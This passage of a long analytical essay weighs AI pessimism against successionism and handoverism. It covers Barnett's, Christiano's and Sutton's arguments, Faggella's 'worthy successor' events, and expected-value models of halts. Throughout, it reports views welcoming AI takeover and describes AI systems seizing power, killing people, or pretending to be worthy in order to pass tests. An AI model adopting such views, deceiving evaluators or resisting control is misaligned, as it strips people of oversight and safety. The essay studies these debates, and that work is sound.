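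Suppose that a halt attempted now has a 2% chance of holding, and that one attempted after a frightening accident would have a 10% chance, or 5% if an earlier attempt had failed. If a later opportunity is certain, waiting for it gives a 10% chance of a successful halt, while trying both times gives 6.9%. But the accident might come too late or be the disaster itself, and if the chance of a usable later opportunity is below about 39%, trying now is better.

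Advocates of a halt give two replies. Scher and colleagues argue that delaying the treaty makes it harder to achieve, because AI may start to improve itself rapidly and the necessary chips may spread too widely to track. As a fallback, Yudkowsky's institute also proposed that governments that aren't ready to stop could build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down dangerous projects at short notice. These governments could then wait for clearer evidence without having to start from nothing when it came. The off switch would be useful to moderates as well.

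Other dangers on the list would hurt people whether or not anyone later builds a superintelligence. A halt might cause a recession and make people more hostile to one another. Humanity would face some dangers for longer, including those from existing AI, that more advanced systems could have reduced. Countries that suspect each other of cheating might fight. And a government or international body with the power to monitor every large computer in the world might use that power for other purposes.

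The last of these is perhaps the most serious objection to a long ban, because a worldwide dictatorship could outlast the danger that justified it. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty carries some risk of this, but they think the present course carries more, since advanced AI would be an excellent tool for surveillance and repression. Their treaty would also monitor only large collections of chips, not home computers. But Bostrom points out that if a pause lasts until ordinary computers can run dangerous models, nobody will be able to govern them, and an authority determined to keep the ban would have to watch everyone.

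The remaining danger is that people postpone superintelligence forever, as they could in Bostrom's timing model. Competition would normally prevent this, but a single international body with wide discretion might keep delaying indefinitely. Yudkowsky's institute thinks it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built a superintelligence, which is one reason it wants a way out of a ban through enhanced human intelligence. If control is impossible, however, a permanent ban is the best outcome available, unless a future run by uncontrolled AI would be better than one without superintelligence.

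## Whether a future run by uncontrolled AI could be better than a human one

Successionists doubt that a world run by uncontrolled AI would be worse than a world without superintelligence. An AI that escapes human control might be conscious or create other conscious beings, and they could live well for billions of years after people are gone. A few successionists don't care much about people. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes a website where supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement for building AI as fast as possible, wrote that they have "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". Others start from the more widely shared idea that a happy life is equally good whatever the creature living it is made of.

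This possibility could decide the question for an extreme pessimist, because building now is worth roughly U, the value of uncontrolled AI. Most of the earlier examples set U at zero. On the scale where a world without superintelligence is worth 10 and controlled AI is worth 100, a pessimist who sets U at 30 has reason to prefer building now to never building.

### Barnett's utilitarian argument

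Utilitarians judge an act by how much wellbeing it produces, no matter who enjoys it. Many of them favor delaying AI to make it safer, because they think even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction outweighs years of slower progress. Matthew Barnett, who also defends acceleration for the sake of people now alive, thinks this reasoning fails for AI. AI systems that wiped out humanity could build their own civilization, which might contain as much wellbeing as ours would have, whereas an asteroid that wiped out all complex life would leave nobody to build one.

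Barnett compares replacement by AI with the way one human generation replaces another. Everyone who runs the world today will eventually die, and people who don't exist yet will take over. Nobody calls that an existential catastrophe. So in Barnett's view, people who think replacement by AI would be uniquely terrible must be relying on a preference for the human species, which is not part of utilitarianism. Barnett agrees that extinction would be a disaster for the people it killed. He also accepts that a utilitarian could favor delay after showing that AI systems would probably be unconscious, suffer, or do less good than humans. But he complains that supporters of delay rarely give evidence for any of these claims.

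Barnett (2024) also argues, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, that humans set a low standard for AI to meet. Few people are utilitarians, and apart from having children, people create conscious creatures mainly to eat them. Most want to preserve wild habitats, however much the animals there suffer. If people kept control of AI, Barnett expects that they would spend most of the wealth it produces on themselves and their families. AI systems that learn from human writing would pick up many human ideas about what is valuable. Even an AI with a pointless goal might have a good life. Barnett imagines a civilization of conscious paperclip makers who enjoy making paperclips, much as a person might enjoy owning an expensive watch.

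Barnett is right that the end of humanity and the end of civilization are different events, and that a utilitarian who fears the end of humanity has to explain how it would reduce total wellbeing. But this shows only that U could be high. One reader objected that calling the opposite view speciesist doesn't make it true that an AI civilization would be about as valuable as a human one. Barnett replied that without evidence either way, we should suspend judgment.

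### Christiano's conditions for a good successor

Christiano's 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" takes up the same question. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, that gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must be worth more than 90. An AI can be much better than extinction and still fall far short of 90.

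Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value that humanity loses by failing to align it. He added that more thought could move the figure to 0% or above 90%.

The essay separates whether an AI deserves moral concern because it can suffer from whether it has preferences we would be glad to see it satisfy. Sympathetic people tend to confuse the two. For the long-run future, Christiano cares mostly about the AI's preferences. People who expect to be happy with whatever AI chooses are usually thinking of it as a child, but he thinks it would be just as accurate to compare it to a corporation. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the galaxy maximizing something like profit, and it isn't obvious that this would be good. It might also be far better than humans at seeming human, which would make anyone who doubted its worth look heartless.

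Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In his deliberately far-fetched example, we simulate a planet until evolution produces a civilization slightly less mature than our own. We then test whether its members would hand their world to a simulated civilization like themselves rather than run a serious risk of extinction. If they would, we give them control of ours. If every civilization did this, they would only be swapping worlds, and the test would stop selfish civilizations from taking a new world without giving up their own. Christiano adds that we might be inside such a simulation ourselves, in which case our generosity could get us out.

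He calls the scheme "completely insane" as a practical plan. One reader thought predicting how the simulated creatures would behave might be about as hard as alignment. Another objected that we would trust these creatures with the universe only if their values were close enough to ours to count as aligned. Christiano defines alignment more narrowly, as an AI trying to do what its operators want.

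Even if we knew how to build an AI that was probably a good successor, Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned one, because people with an aligned AI can think for longer and still hand over control later. Building a good successor is his Plan B in case alignment proves too hard. But this plan requires developers to be able to choose what kind of AI they build, and an extreme pessimist may believe they can't. Christiano suggests that making a good successor is a separate problem that could turn out to be easier than alignment. He may be right, but a pessimist who relies on this needs a reason to think that people who can't make an AI do what they want can make it decent.

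### What the reasons for pessimism predict

Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster mainly because they think present training methods produce systems with strange goals that nobody chose. If they are right, those goals are unlikely to lead to anything we would value. *Losing the Future*, part of the online material for their book, describes a region of space ten thousand light-years in radius where machines harvest the energy of every star "and nobody and nothing is happy about this".

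*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* is written by self-described technophiles, not people hostile to machines. They hope to love whatever strange minds humanity might build or meet, and they say that rushing to superintelligence would ruin those hopes. An extreme pessimist who shares their reasoning can't easily become a successionist, because the argument that control is unlikely also implies that U is low.

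Barnett's hope that AI will absorb human values from its training data avoids this problem but weakens the pessimism. An AI that learned enough human morality to run a good civilization might also have learned enough to respect what people want, which would make alignment more likely. Here are two theories about how training works out, with invented numbers:

| | Chance of control | Value of uncontrolled AI |
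|---|---|---|
| Training produces goals unrelated to human ones | 0.1% | 1 |
| Training passes on much of human morality | 30% | 60 |

Someone who puts the overall chance of control at 1% can give the second theory a probability of only about 3%. If control then fails, U is about 2, far below the 10 points for a world without superintelligence. For U to reach 10, the second theory would need a probability of about 20%, which would raise the chance of control to about 6%. The exact figures don't matter much, but someone who is very hopeful about the values AI learns must also be more hopeful about control, unless something else makes control impossible.

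Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI, has compared AI with human dictators. Its essay *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that AI systems may well turn out more ethical than people, since developers reward them for good behavior far more than evolution rewarded us. But if an AI has seized power, that suggests the attempt to align it failed. The essay therefore allows that such an AI might have very alien values and do nothing worthwhile, which it considers less likely for a human dictator. Successionists face the same problem, because the average chatbot's good behavior is weak evidence of how good an AI would be if it had taken control against its makers' wishes.

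An AI could also be mildly kind to us and still do little good with the rest of the universe. In the discussion of Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a commenter disputed that AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all, and put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50%. Being spared matters enormously to the people who survive, but on the impersonal view, nearly all the value of the future depends on what happens beyond Earth, and an AI that leaves us one planet may do nothing good with the others. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly predicts that even a takeover that didn't cause extinction would probably make the future much less good.

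### Pessimists who can consistently welcome uncontrolled AI

A pessimist who doubts that humans can control AI can still consistently think a future run by it could be better than a human one, as long as they don't also assume its values would be bad. Yampolskiy's view that nobody can control a superintelligence doesn't imply that it would be cruel or have worthless goals, just as a parent's inability to control a grown child doesn't imply that the child is wicked.

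*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sorts outcomes by whether people keep control and whether the AI is aligned. It ranks losing control of an aligned AI that enhances human welfare as the best of the bad outcomes. If that AI does what humanity wants, the outcome counts as control in the broad sense, so an extreme pessimist must think it very unlikely. But an unaligned AI could still be decent. It might ignore our instructions and use the galaxy in ways few humans would choose, while caring about the wellbeing of every conscious creature. Someone who expects this can consistently think that control is hopeless and that U is high. They need separate evidence that the AI would be decent, because the impossibility of controlling it isn't evidence for or against its decency.

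Another consistent position is that it doesn't matter what a mind wants as long as it is conscious and gets it. A galaxy of contented paperclip makers would then be about as good as a galaxy of contented people, and the prediction that training produces strange goals would not lower U. Most people will find this hard to accept, but one reader of Christiano's essay came close to it, arguing that the values of our own descendants in a million years may seem just as ridiculous to us as paperclip making. A critic answered that a caveman would find modern life bizarre too, yet houses are just a better version of what he wanted from a cave.

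A pessimist could also have a low opinion of human civilization. If people would spread factory farming to other planets or end up under a permanent dictatorship, a world without superintelligence may be worth much less than 10, and even a mediocre AI future could be better. A pessimist who argues this still has to compare humans with AI, because an AI that learned from human behavior might do the same things more efficiently.

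Not everyone who wants AI to make humanity's decisions belongs in this group. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AI, but only to systems that people have already aligned and tested well. An extreme pessimist thinks people will probably never meet this condition.

### Building now or keeping the option

Even a high U doesn't show that people should build a superintelligence now. If a halt holds for fifty years, they can still build one afterwards, including an uncontrolled one. They lose the good that AI could have done in the meantime, but on the impersonal view this loss is tiny. If civilization would otherwise last 100 million years, fifty years is one two-millionth of that, so waiting is worthwhile if it improves the rest of the future by more than 0.00005%.

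The greater danger, as in Binder's model, is that something else destroys civilization before anyone builds. Let z be the chance of that during the wait, and k the chance of control afterwards. If control has practically no chance today, building now is worth U, while waiting is worth

(1 − z) × [k × 100 + (1 − k) × U].

Building now is therefore better only if

U > 100 × (1 − z) × k / [1 − (1 − z) × (1 − k)].

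If z is zero, the right side is 100. When waiting is safe, in other words, uncontrolled AI must be better than controlled AI to justify building now. Some danger lowers the requirement:

| Chance of control after the wait | U must exceed this if waiting carries a 1% risk of ruin | U must exceed this if waiting carries a 5% risk of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99 | 94 |
| 10% | 91 | 66 |
| 2% | 66 | 28 |
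| 1% | 50 | 16 |

A 5% risk corresponds to about 0.1% a year, the background danger in Binder's example. If U is 25, as Christiano guesses, building now is better only if waiting carries that much risk and still leaves the chance of control at about 1%. People who expect a long delay to make control likely should wait unless they think uncontrolled AI would be almost as good as controlled AI. If control will never be possible, the choice is between uncontrolled AI and never building superintelligence. Building is then better as long as U exceeds 10, the value of a world without superintelligence. This is why Yampolskiy's kind of pessimism is more compatible with successionism than Yudkowsky and Soares's.

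In an online discussion, one defender of unaligned AI assigned rough values to four outcomes. Aligned AI was worth 100 if built tomorrow but 50 if built in a century, because today's people and communities would be gone by then. Unaligned AI was worth 15 tomorrow and 25 in a century. On those values, an extreme pessimist should wait the whole century even if the delay doesn't improve the chance of alignment, because building tomorrow would then be better only if that chance were above about 17%.

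The other participant in the discussion thought that a future run by AI systems that had seized power would have 10% to 30% of the value of one under human control. They rated a future run by aliens higher, at 50% to 90%, because aliens are in a position more like ours. The defender found this bizarre, since AI systems learn from human data and aliens don't.

### Barnett's reply about the direction of change

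When a reader argued that a few years' delay is trivial next to a chance of improving the whole future, Barnett answered that nobody knows whether delay would improve it. AI might develop better values than ours, and a delay could then entrench the worse human ones. He also thinks it would be foolish to commit to a pause on odds of 51 to 49 in its favor, since the next argument could reverse them. He thinks it would be better to decide based on effects we can estimate, which for him means the effects on people now alive.

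A utilitarian might not ignore a 51-to-49 lean when so much is at stake. If the future is otherwise worth 100 points, and delay would make it either 10 points better or 10 points worse, a 51-to-49 lean towards better is worth 0.2 points in expectation. That is thousands of times as much as the fifty lost years, but much less than the 5 points civilization would lose in expectation from a 5% risk of ruin while it waits. So Barnett's doubt about whether delay would make the future better or worse is a serious reply only if waiting is dangerous.

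Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. Suppose controlled AI is worth 100 and uncontrolled AI is equally likely to be worth 40 or 160. Building uncontrolled AI now is then worth 100 on average. If people first learned how to control AI and found out which value was right, they could keep control if it was 40 and hand it over if it was 160, for an average of 130. If waiting carries a 5% risk of ruin, that average falls to about 124.

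In response to Barnett's 2024 essay, a reader raised this point and argued that utilitarians should support alignment to keep the option of a handover. Barnett found it arbitrary to leave the decision to the values of the human species. He wrote that humans will be replaced in any case, either by their children or by AI, so delay isn't neutral. Another participant noted that the option is valuable only if humanity would use it well. In the example, waiting is better if the chance that people would act on what they learned is above about 18%. The option has no value for someone who thinks humanity would never hand over power, however strong the evidence.

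However, an extreme pessimist usually can't claim to have no idea whether AI would do more good or less. If they expect control to fail because training produces goals unrelated to human ones, they have a reason to think that AI built now would do less good. Barnett's agnosticism fits somebody who hasn't formed a view about what goals AI will have.

### Loyalty to humanity

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, rejects succession because she prefers her own kind. She does not claim that biological humans have a special kind of value, and agrees that such a claim would be hard to justify. She would not agree to have her relatives sterilized so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she feels the same about replacing humanity.

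Panickssery would accept humans changing very gradually, with each generation descending from the last and the parents approving of the change, as happened when our ancestors evolved from apes. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become intelligent and good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Even if the llamas are better in every way, the chimpanzees would have no reason to welcome them.

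One commenter replied that people have other inborn preferences that they try to overcome, such as the wish to hurt anyone who opposes them. Another answered that hurting people conflicts with most of our other aims, whereas loyalty to family usually doesn't. The first commenter wasn't convinced, because a world reserved for humans might have to exclude a great variety of happy minds. They also thought people might come to love an AI successor as they love grandchildren, though they would want to meet it first.

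Barnett objects that this kind of loyalty may put an abstract category ahead of individuals. Someone who cares above all about preserving the species should accept a hundred-year delay in curing aging, and billions of early deaths, if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. This is a fair challenge to someone who values *Homo sapiens* as such, but it has less force against Panickssery, who cares about particular people and the descendants they hope to have.

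A strict utilitarian won't be persuaded, but most people aren't strict utilitarians, and a preference for humans can change the decision without being absolute. If someone cares a quarter as much about what happens to AI systems as about what happens to humans, an AI future that an impartial judge would value at 30 is worth 7.5 to them, less than a world without superintelligence.

Panickssery thinks the risk from AI is low, but concedes that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor. That advice suits pessimists who believe we are doomed whatever anyone does, but not those who believe we are doomed only if somebody builds superintelligence.

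### Doubts about AI consciousness

On most impartial views, a future without any conscious beings would be worth little or nothing. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that superintelligence will work in a non-conscious way, just as a robot arm works without the blood that a human arm needs. Their argument that superintelligence would kill everyone doesn't depend on this guess, but their picture of an empty future partly does.

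Barnett thinks consciousness is probably common among complex minds. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved at least twice. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a machine could copy. A reader replied that this argument will not persuade people who see intelligence as pure skill at achieving goals. They think consciousness, curiosity and friendship are extra features of animal minds, and that an AI could become extremely powerful without them.

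Moderate doubt about whether AI would be conscious doesn't settle the matter. If an AI civilization would be worth 30 if conscious and 0 if not, U is still 21 at a 70% chance of consciousness. At a 20% chance, U is 6, and never building would be better. Some defenders of AI add that advanced systems might be more conscious than we are, which would raise these figures. But a conscious AI could be miserable, or could fill the galaxy with things that aren't conscious. A good future requires many minds with good lives, and an AI that doesn't care about producing them would do so only by accident. Decades of research might also reduce our uncertainty about consciousness, which is a further reason to keep the option of building later.

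### Futures worse than extinction

An uncontrolled AI could also create suffering on an enormous scale. A reader of Christiano's essay raised this fear and quoted a paper on how it could happen. Pain seems to have evolved because it helps animals pursue their goals. A superintelligence that needed huge numbers of robots or software workers might give them something like pain if that made them more effective. Some empathy restrains humans, but an AI with no rivals may never have had a reason to develop any.

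How likely an uncontrolled AI is to create vast numbers of suffering minds depends on what kinds of minds can suffer. If simple programs can, an AI that doesn't care about suffering might create many such minds, but if suffering requires a complicated sense of self, it may be rarer. A reader of Barnett's essay thought that intelligent systems could see what would harm them and so probably wouldn't need anything as crude as pain, but that fear and stress might still be useful to them.

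A small chance of a future worse than extinction can outweigh a larger chance of a good one. Suppose that uncontrolled AI has a 20% chance of producing a future worth 60 and otherwise leaves the universe empty. U is then 12, slightly better than never building. Adding a 5% chance of a future as bad as controlled AI would be good lowers U to 7. If that future is ten times as bad, U is −38, and extinction would be better than uncontrolled AI.

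A negative U strengthens the case for a halt. In this example, attempting a halt with even a 2% chance of holding would gain about 1 point, compared with 0.2 points if uncontrolled AI meant extinction. A negative U also makes a poor chance of controlling AI less attractive, because failure would be worse than extinction.

Successionists can reply that people also cause suffering on a large scale. Barnett's example of farm animals is fair, and a human civilization with powerful AI could make their suffering much worse. But people have sometimes restrained themselves after recognizing that other creatures suffer, while an AI with goals unrelated to ours might never have a reason to. A pessimist who expects AI to share that concern is again assuming that training passes on some of the human values they doubted it could instill.

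### AI successors to an extinct humanity

Some philosophers would welcome AI successors only if humanity were already dying out. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that humans have intrinsic value and should try to survive. But if climate change or an incurable virus were slowly killing everyone, they think it would be worth building humanoid robots to carry on part of what we value. The robots could learn to imitate particular people with the help of those people's recorded memories, and an algorithm could help decide which human traits to keep.

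Lavazza and Vilaça think such robots probably wouldn't be conscious in the way we are, but would still have some value because they could behave morally, preserve human culture and perhaps restart life from chemicals, so that conscious beings might one day evolve again. They also suggest that a superintelligence that wiped us out could be a "super-successor", since humans would have created and educated it.

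Erler doubts this last suggestion in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary in the same journal, *Philosophy & Technology*. People usually fear an unconscious tool that pursues a goal perversely, for instance by giving everyone cancer to find a cure faster. There is little reason to expect such a system to have the qualities that Lavazza and Vilaça want in a successor. It might also prevent people from making better successors, because they would compete with it for computing resources. Lavazza and Vilaça hoped that a network of good successors could resist a hostile AI, but Erler points out that anyone able to build such a network would already have solved the AI safety problem.

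Erler also questions the value of successors that have no experiences. Few of us would want decades of extra life if we had to spend them like sleepwalkers, even if we wrote great books or played brilliant chess. A world of unconscious machines that kept making discoveries nobody could appreciate seems to have the same defect. Erler thinks the proposal would be much stronger if the successors were conscious.

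In *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça answered that people can both try to prevent extinction and prepare successors, just as they can drive carefully and buy insurance. They also suggested hybrid successors that combine electronics with lab-grown human brain tissue, which might be more likely to be conscious. They regard human extinction as the worst case and don't want anyone to hasten it.

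Designing successors as this kind of insurance makes sense against a virus. It protects much less against AI itself, because the designers would have to give the successors the right values, and an extreme pessimist believes that nobody knows how to do that.

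## Whether an inevitable takeover is a reason to hand over power

Some people would accept rule by AI without thinking it better than human rule, because they believe it is coming anyway. They reason roughly like this:

1. AI will take over sooner or later, whatever anyone does.
2. So resistance can't keep people in power.
3. But people can still influence what kind of AI takes over, or how it treats them.
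4. So they should stop resisting, and either prepare a good successor or make peace with whatever comes.

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with an employee of a big AI company who saw permanent rule by an AI as the only option after superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point". He would have preferred another outcome, but he hoped the AI would be benevolent and thought its rule would be much better than everyone dying.

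Extreme pessimism alone doesn't establish step 1. An extreme pessimist believes that AI will take over if anybody builds a superintelligence soon, but step 1 also requires that somebody will build one soon.

### Sutton, Moravec and Faggella

The best-known recent version comes from Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in the field. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he argues that humanity has no government or organization that can decide for everyone how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed us. He allows that this could turn out well or badly, but encourages people to feel positive about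 it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar case decades earlier. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that a country that gave up technological progress would lose to its rivals militarily or economically, and that if the whole world gave it up, a plague or an asteroid would eventually destroy humanity. In *Robot* (1999), he described intelligent machines as our children and thought we should give them every advantage and bow out when we can no longer contribute.

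Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organizes events on how to build a "Worthy Successor", an AI so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Faggella compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether something else might carry the flame further. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if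 no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

### What inevitability leaves open

Sutton calls the four steps "clear and sure to happen", and his argument that a takeover is inevitable requires them to be. If each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be only a 66% chance that all four are true.

The first step looks weakest as an argument against a ban. Governments can agree on one prohibition without agreeing on how to run the world. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including countries that agree on little else. The treaty shows that a world without a common government can sometimes stop doing something. But countries gave up much less to keep it than they would to keep a ban on superintelligence, so it doesn't show that such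 a ban would hold.

Even if the four steps are true, they don't establish when the takeover will happen. If it has a 1% chance of happening each year, it has a 99.996% chance of happening within a thousand years but less than a 10% chance of happening in the next ten. Halving the yearly chance would double the average wait from 100 years to 200, and the takeover would remain just as inevitable. Sutton doesn't treat "inevitable" as meaning "soon". At an event in Singapore, he called AI "the inevitable next step in the development of the universe" but suggested that superintelligent agents were several decades away, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*.

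Moravec's argument has the same gap. The risk of a plague or an asteroid is a reason not to give up advanced technology forever, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to build a superintelligence this decade or in a century. Competition between countries is a more urgent reason to build one, but it can make a takeover inevitable only if a treaty can't restrain it.

Even if ordinary humans will inevitably lose power, their successors could also be enhanced humans rather than AIs. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Varieties of doom* summarized its position as saying that ordinary humans can't compete for long, so the choice is between strange enhanced humans and strange AIs. Sutton's conclusion also covers augmented humans. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make some people far more intelligent before anyone builds a superintelligence, so they could accept that the most intelligent beings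 will end up with the power and still want a ban on AI.

People in the San Francisco AI industry may feel that nobody can stop partly because of a coordination problem. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes Teslo's observation that some of them want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. If they are right about themselves, each company's progress is close to inevitable as long as the others continue, but a law that bound all of them could change that. People who want such a law are giving up on it when they call the outcome inevitable.

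### Whether the inevitable deserves a welcome

In the abstract of his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton writes that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". The conclusion doesn't follow. The sun will eventually make Earth too hot for life, but that is no reason to welcome this outcome or hasten it.

Sutton has other reasons for his optimism. He told Patel that understanding intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities, and that the universe is passing from an age of replication to an age of design. In his view, we can make children without knowing how their minds work, but we will understand the minds we design and be able to change them. He also thinks humanity's record is fairly bad, and that we shouldn't feel entitled to have things our way because we were here first. These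 would be reasons to welcome AI even if we could easily prevent it, so its inevitability doesn't strengthen them.

The point about design is hard to reconcile with extreme pessimism. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about present training methods, a superintelligence built soon would belong to Sutton's age of replication, because people could copy it without knowing how it worked. Someone who shares Sutton's hope for minds that we understand therefore has a reason to delay building a superintelligence until we understand how it would work.

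Patel accepted all four steps but not the cheerful attitude. He pointed out that Nazis were human too, and that we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. If someone said that things are bad and need to change, he would reply that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, and added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. A takeover by uncontrolled AI would not meet that standard.

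Sutton also compares AI systems to children. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing, and said there was nothing sacred about human DNA. But parents restrain children who are about to hurt someone, and humans have thousands of generations of experience with how children turn out.

Other successionists treat a trend as a purpose. Teslo quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that calls humans a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, speaks of having faith in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems, according to Vox. Even if the universe had such a drive, people would still have to decide whether they liked where it was going. Few people feel guilty about using contraception,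 even though evolution "drives" animals to have as many surviving offspring as they can.

### Handing over to an AI that people have aligned

In late 2026, much of the argument about giving power to AI was about a different proposal. Scott Alexander's *Against Against Handover* (2026) distinguishes successionism, in which AI takes over and kills people or tramples on their interests, from "handoverism", in which people put aligned AI in charge because it would serve them well. Alexander sees the state as a provider of services such as public order, and thinks that if robot legislators did the job better, people should be as willing to use them as robot garbage collectors. He describes five versions of handoverism, the boldest of which, as Teslo quotes it, would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit once people had determined it was "fully aligned".

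This idea is now controversial inside the industry. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei agree that humans will and should safely hand over authority, which the company disputed. Amodei responded that turning over governance to AI was "a terrible idea". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports his argument that advocates of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions, and that even if they were right, people shouldn't give up self-determination for efficiency. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's earlier writing and from what other Anthropic leaders have said more openly. Williams also cites Teslo's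 estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community favors a handover.

An extreme pessimist can't use Alexander's argument, because it assumes that people have managed to align the AI. Mowshowitz, whose position is closer to the pessimist's, knows of no plan for a world with superintelligence that avoids a handover and is less doomed than one. He concludes that the only real alternative is not to build superintelligence. So people who agree that superintelligence means AI rule can still disagree about whether to prepare for that or stop development.

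### Choosing a successor's character

To build a worthy successor, people would have to give an AI the right traits and check that they had succeeded. This requires developers to choose an AI's values, as Christiano's plan for a good successor does, and extreme pessimists think developers can't do that.

A worthy successor may be an easier target, because many different characters would be good enough. Suppose a pessimist gives developers a 1% chance of making an AI that does what people want and a 5% chance of making one that is worthy in Faggella's sense. On the scale where a world without superintelligence is worth 10 and controlled AI is worth 100, let a worthy successor be worth 80 and anything else 0. Trying to build one is then worth 4, less than the 10 for a world without superintelligence. The attempt would be better only if its chance of success were above 12.5%, and someone who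 thinks developers have that much influence over an AI's values is not an extreme pessimist about training, whatever they think about keeping control.

Checking is also harder for a pessimist. Imagine a test that passes every worthy AI and wrongly passes 5% of the others. Here is the chance that an AI which passes is really worthy:

| Share of AIs that are worthy | Test wrongly passes 5% of the others | Test wrongly passes 50% of the others |
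|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 2% |
| 30% | 90% | 46% |

The right-hand column covers unworthy systems that are good at pretending to be worthy. A moderate with a good test could reasonably trust the result, but an extreme pessimist who saw the same AI pass the same test should still expect it to be pretending. Teslo asks how anyone could determine that a godlike AI was benevolent, and this is much harder for people who already believed that almost none would be.

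All this makes haste a strange response to Faggella's question, though the question isn't pointless. Faggella himself told Wired in 2025 that his group was, if anything, in favor of slowing AI down to make sure it was going in the right direction.

### Improving what comes after people

If extinction is almost certain, the argument for a successor becomes much stronger. Even Panickssery grants that a worthy successor would then be worth trying to build. Dying people often care about what they leave behind, and a slightly better future after humanity might be the only improvement left.

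Suppose a halt has a 5% chance of holding and control is hopeless, so uncontrolled AI takes over otherwise. A world without superintelligence is again worth 10, and uncontrolled AI is worth 1. Raising the halt's chance of holding by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (10 − 1) = 0.09 to the expected value. Work on successors adds as much if it raises the value of uncontrolled AI from 1 to about 1.1, which is like adding a 0.1% chance of a future as good as one with controlled AI.

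That is a low bar, and a pessimist with an impersonal view should take it seriously. But someone still has to clear it, and the same ignorance that makes alignment hopeless makes it hard to say which research would improve an uncontrolled AI's goals at all. A better future after everyone now alive has died is worth nothing to someone who cares only about those people.

Some work on AI successors doesn't interfere with efforts to prevent a takeover. Philosophers can study which minds are conscious, and archivists can preserve a record of human culture, without bringing superintelligence closer. Developers who are going to train powerful systems anyway could avoid teaching them cruelty or spite. This would help whether or not the systems later escaped control, and most of the people doing it would not otherwise have been negotiating treaties.

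Successor research does compete with efforts to maintain a halt when it requires more powerful AI or draws on the same small group of researchers and donors. The two also compete for public attention. A government that hears experts discussing which AI should replace us may conclude that they have stopped objecting. In the example, a project that raised the value of uncontrolled AI by 0.1 would have no net benefit if it also lowered the halt's chance of holding by a little over one percentage point.

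### Reasons an uncontrolled AI might spare people

People might also hand over power in the hope of surviving, and that hope has some basis. In a 2023 post on his views about doom, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%, which implies about even odds that a takeover would leave most people alive.

His main reason, which he gave in comments on LessWrong the same year, was that an AI with the resources of a solar system or a galaxy would need very little of them to spare us. He guessed that it might take about a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is around $100 a year, and most human societies would spend more than that on many things they care about only slightly. An AI that picked up even a little concern for existing creatures might therefore leave us alone.

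In 2025 notes on fatalities from AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considers how people would die. An AI might kill many people while seizing power, to stop them from fighting back. Its factories and power stations might later make Earth uninhabitable. But it might care about people a little, or expect some other powerful being to reward it for treating them well. Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about the death toll shouldn't much change what people do, because a takeover would be terrible either way.

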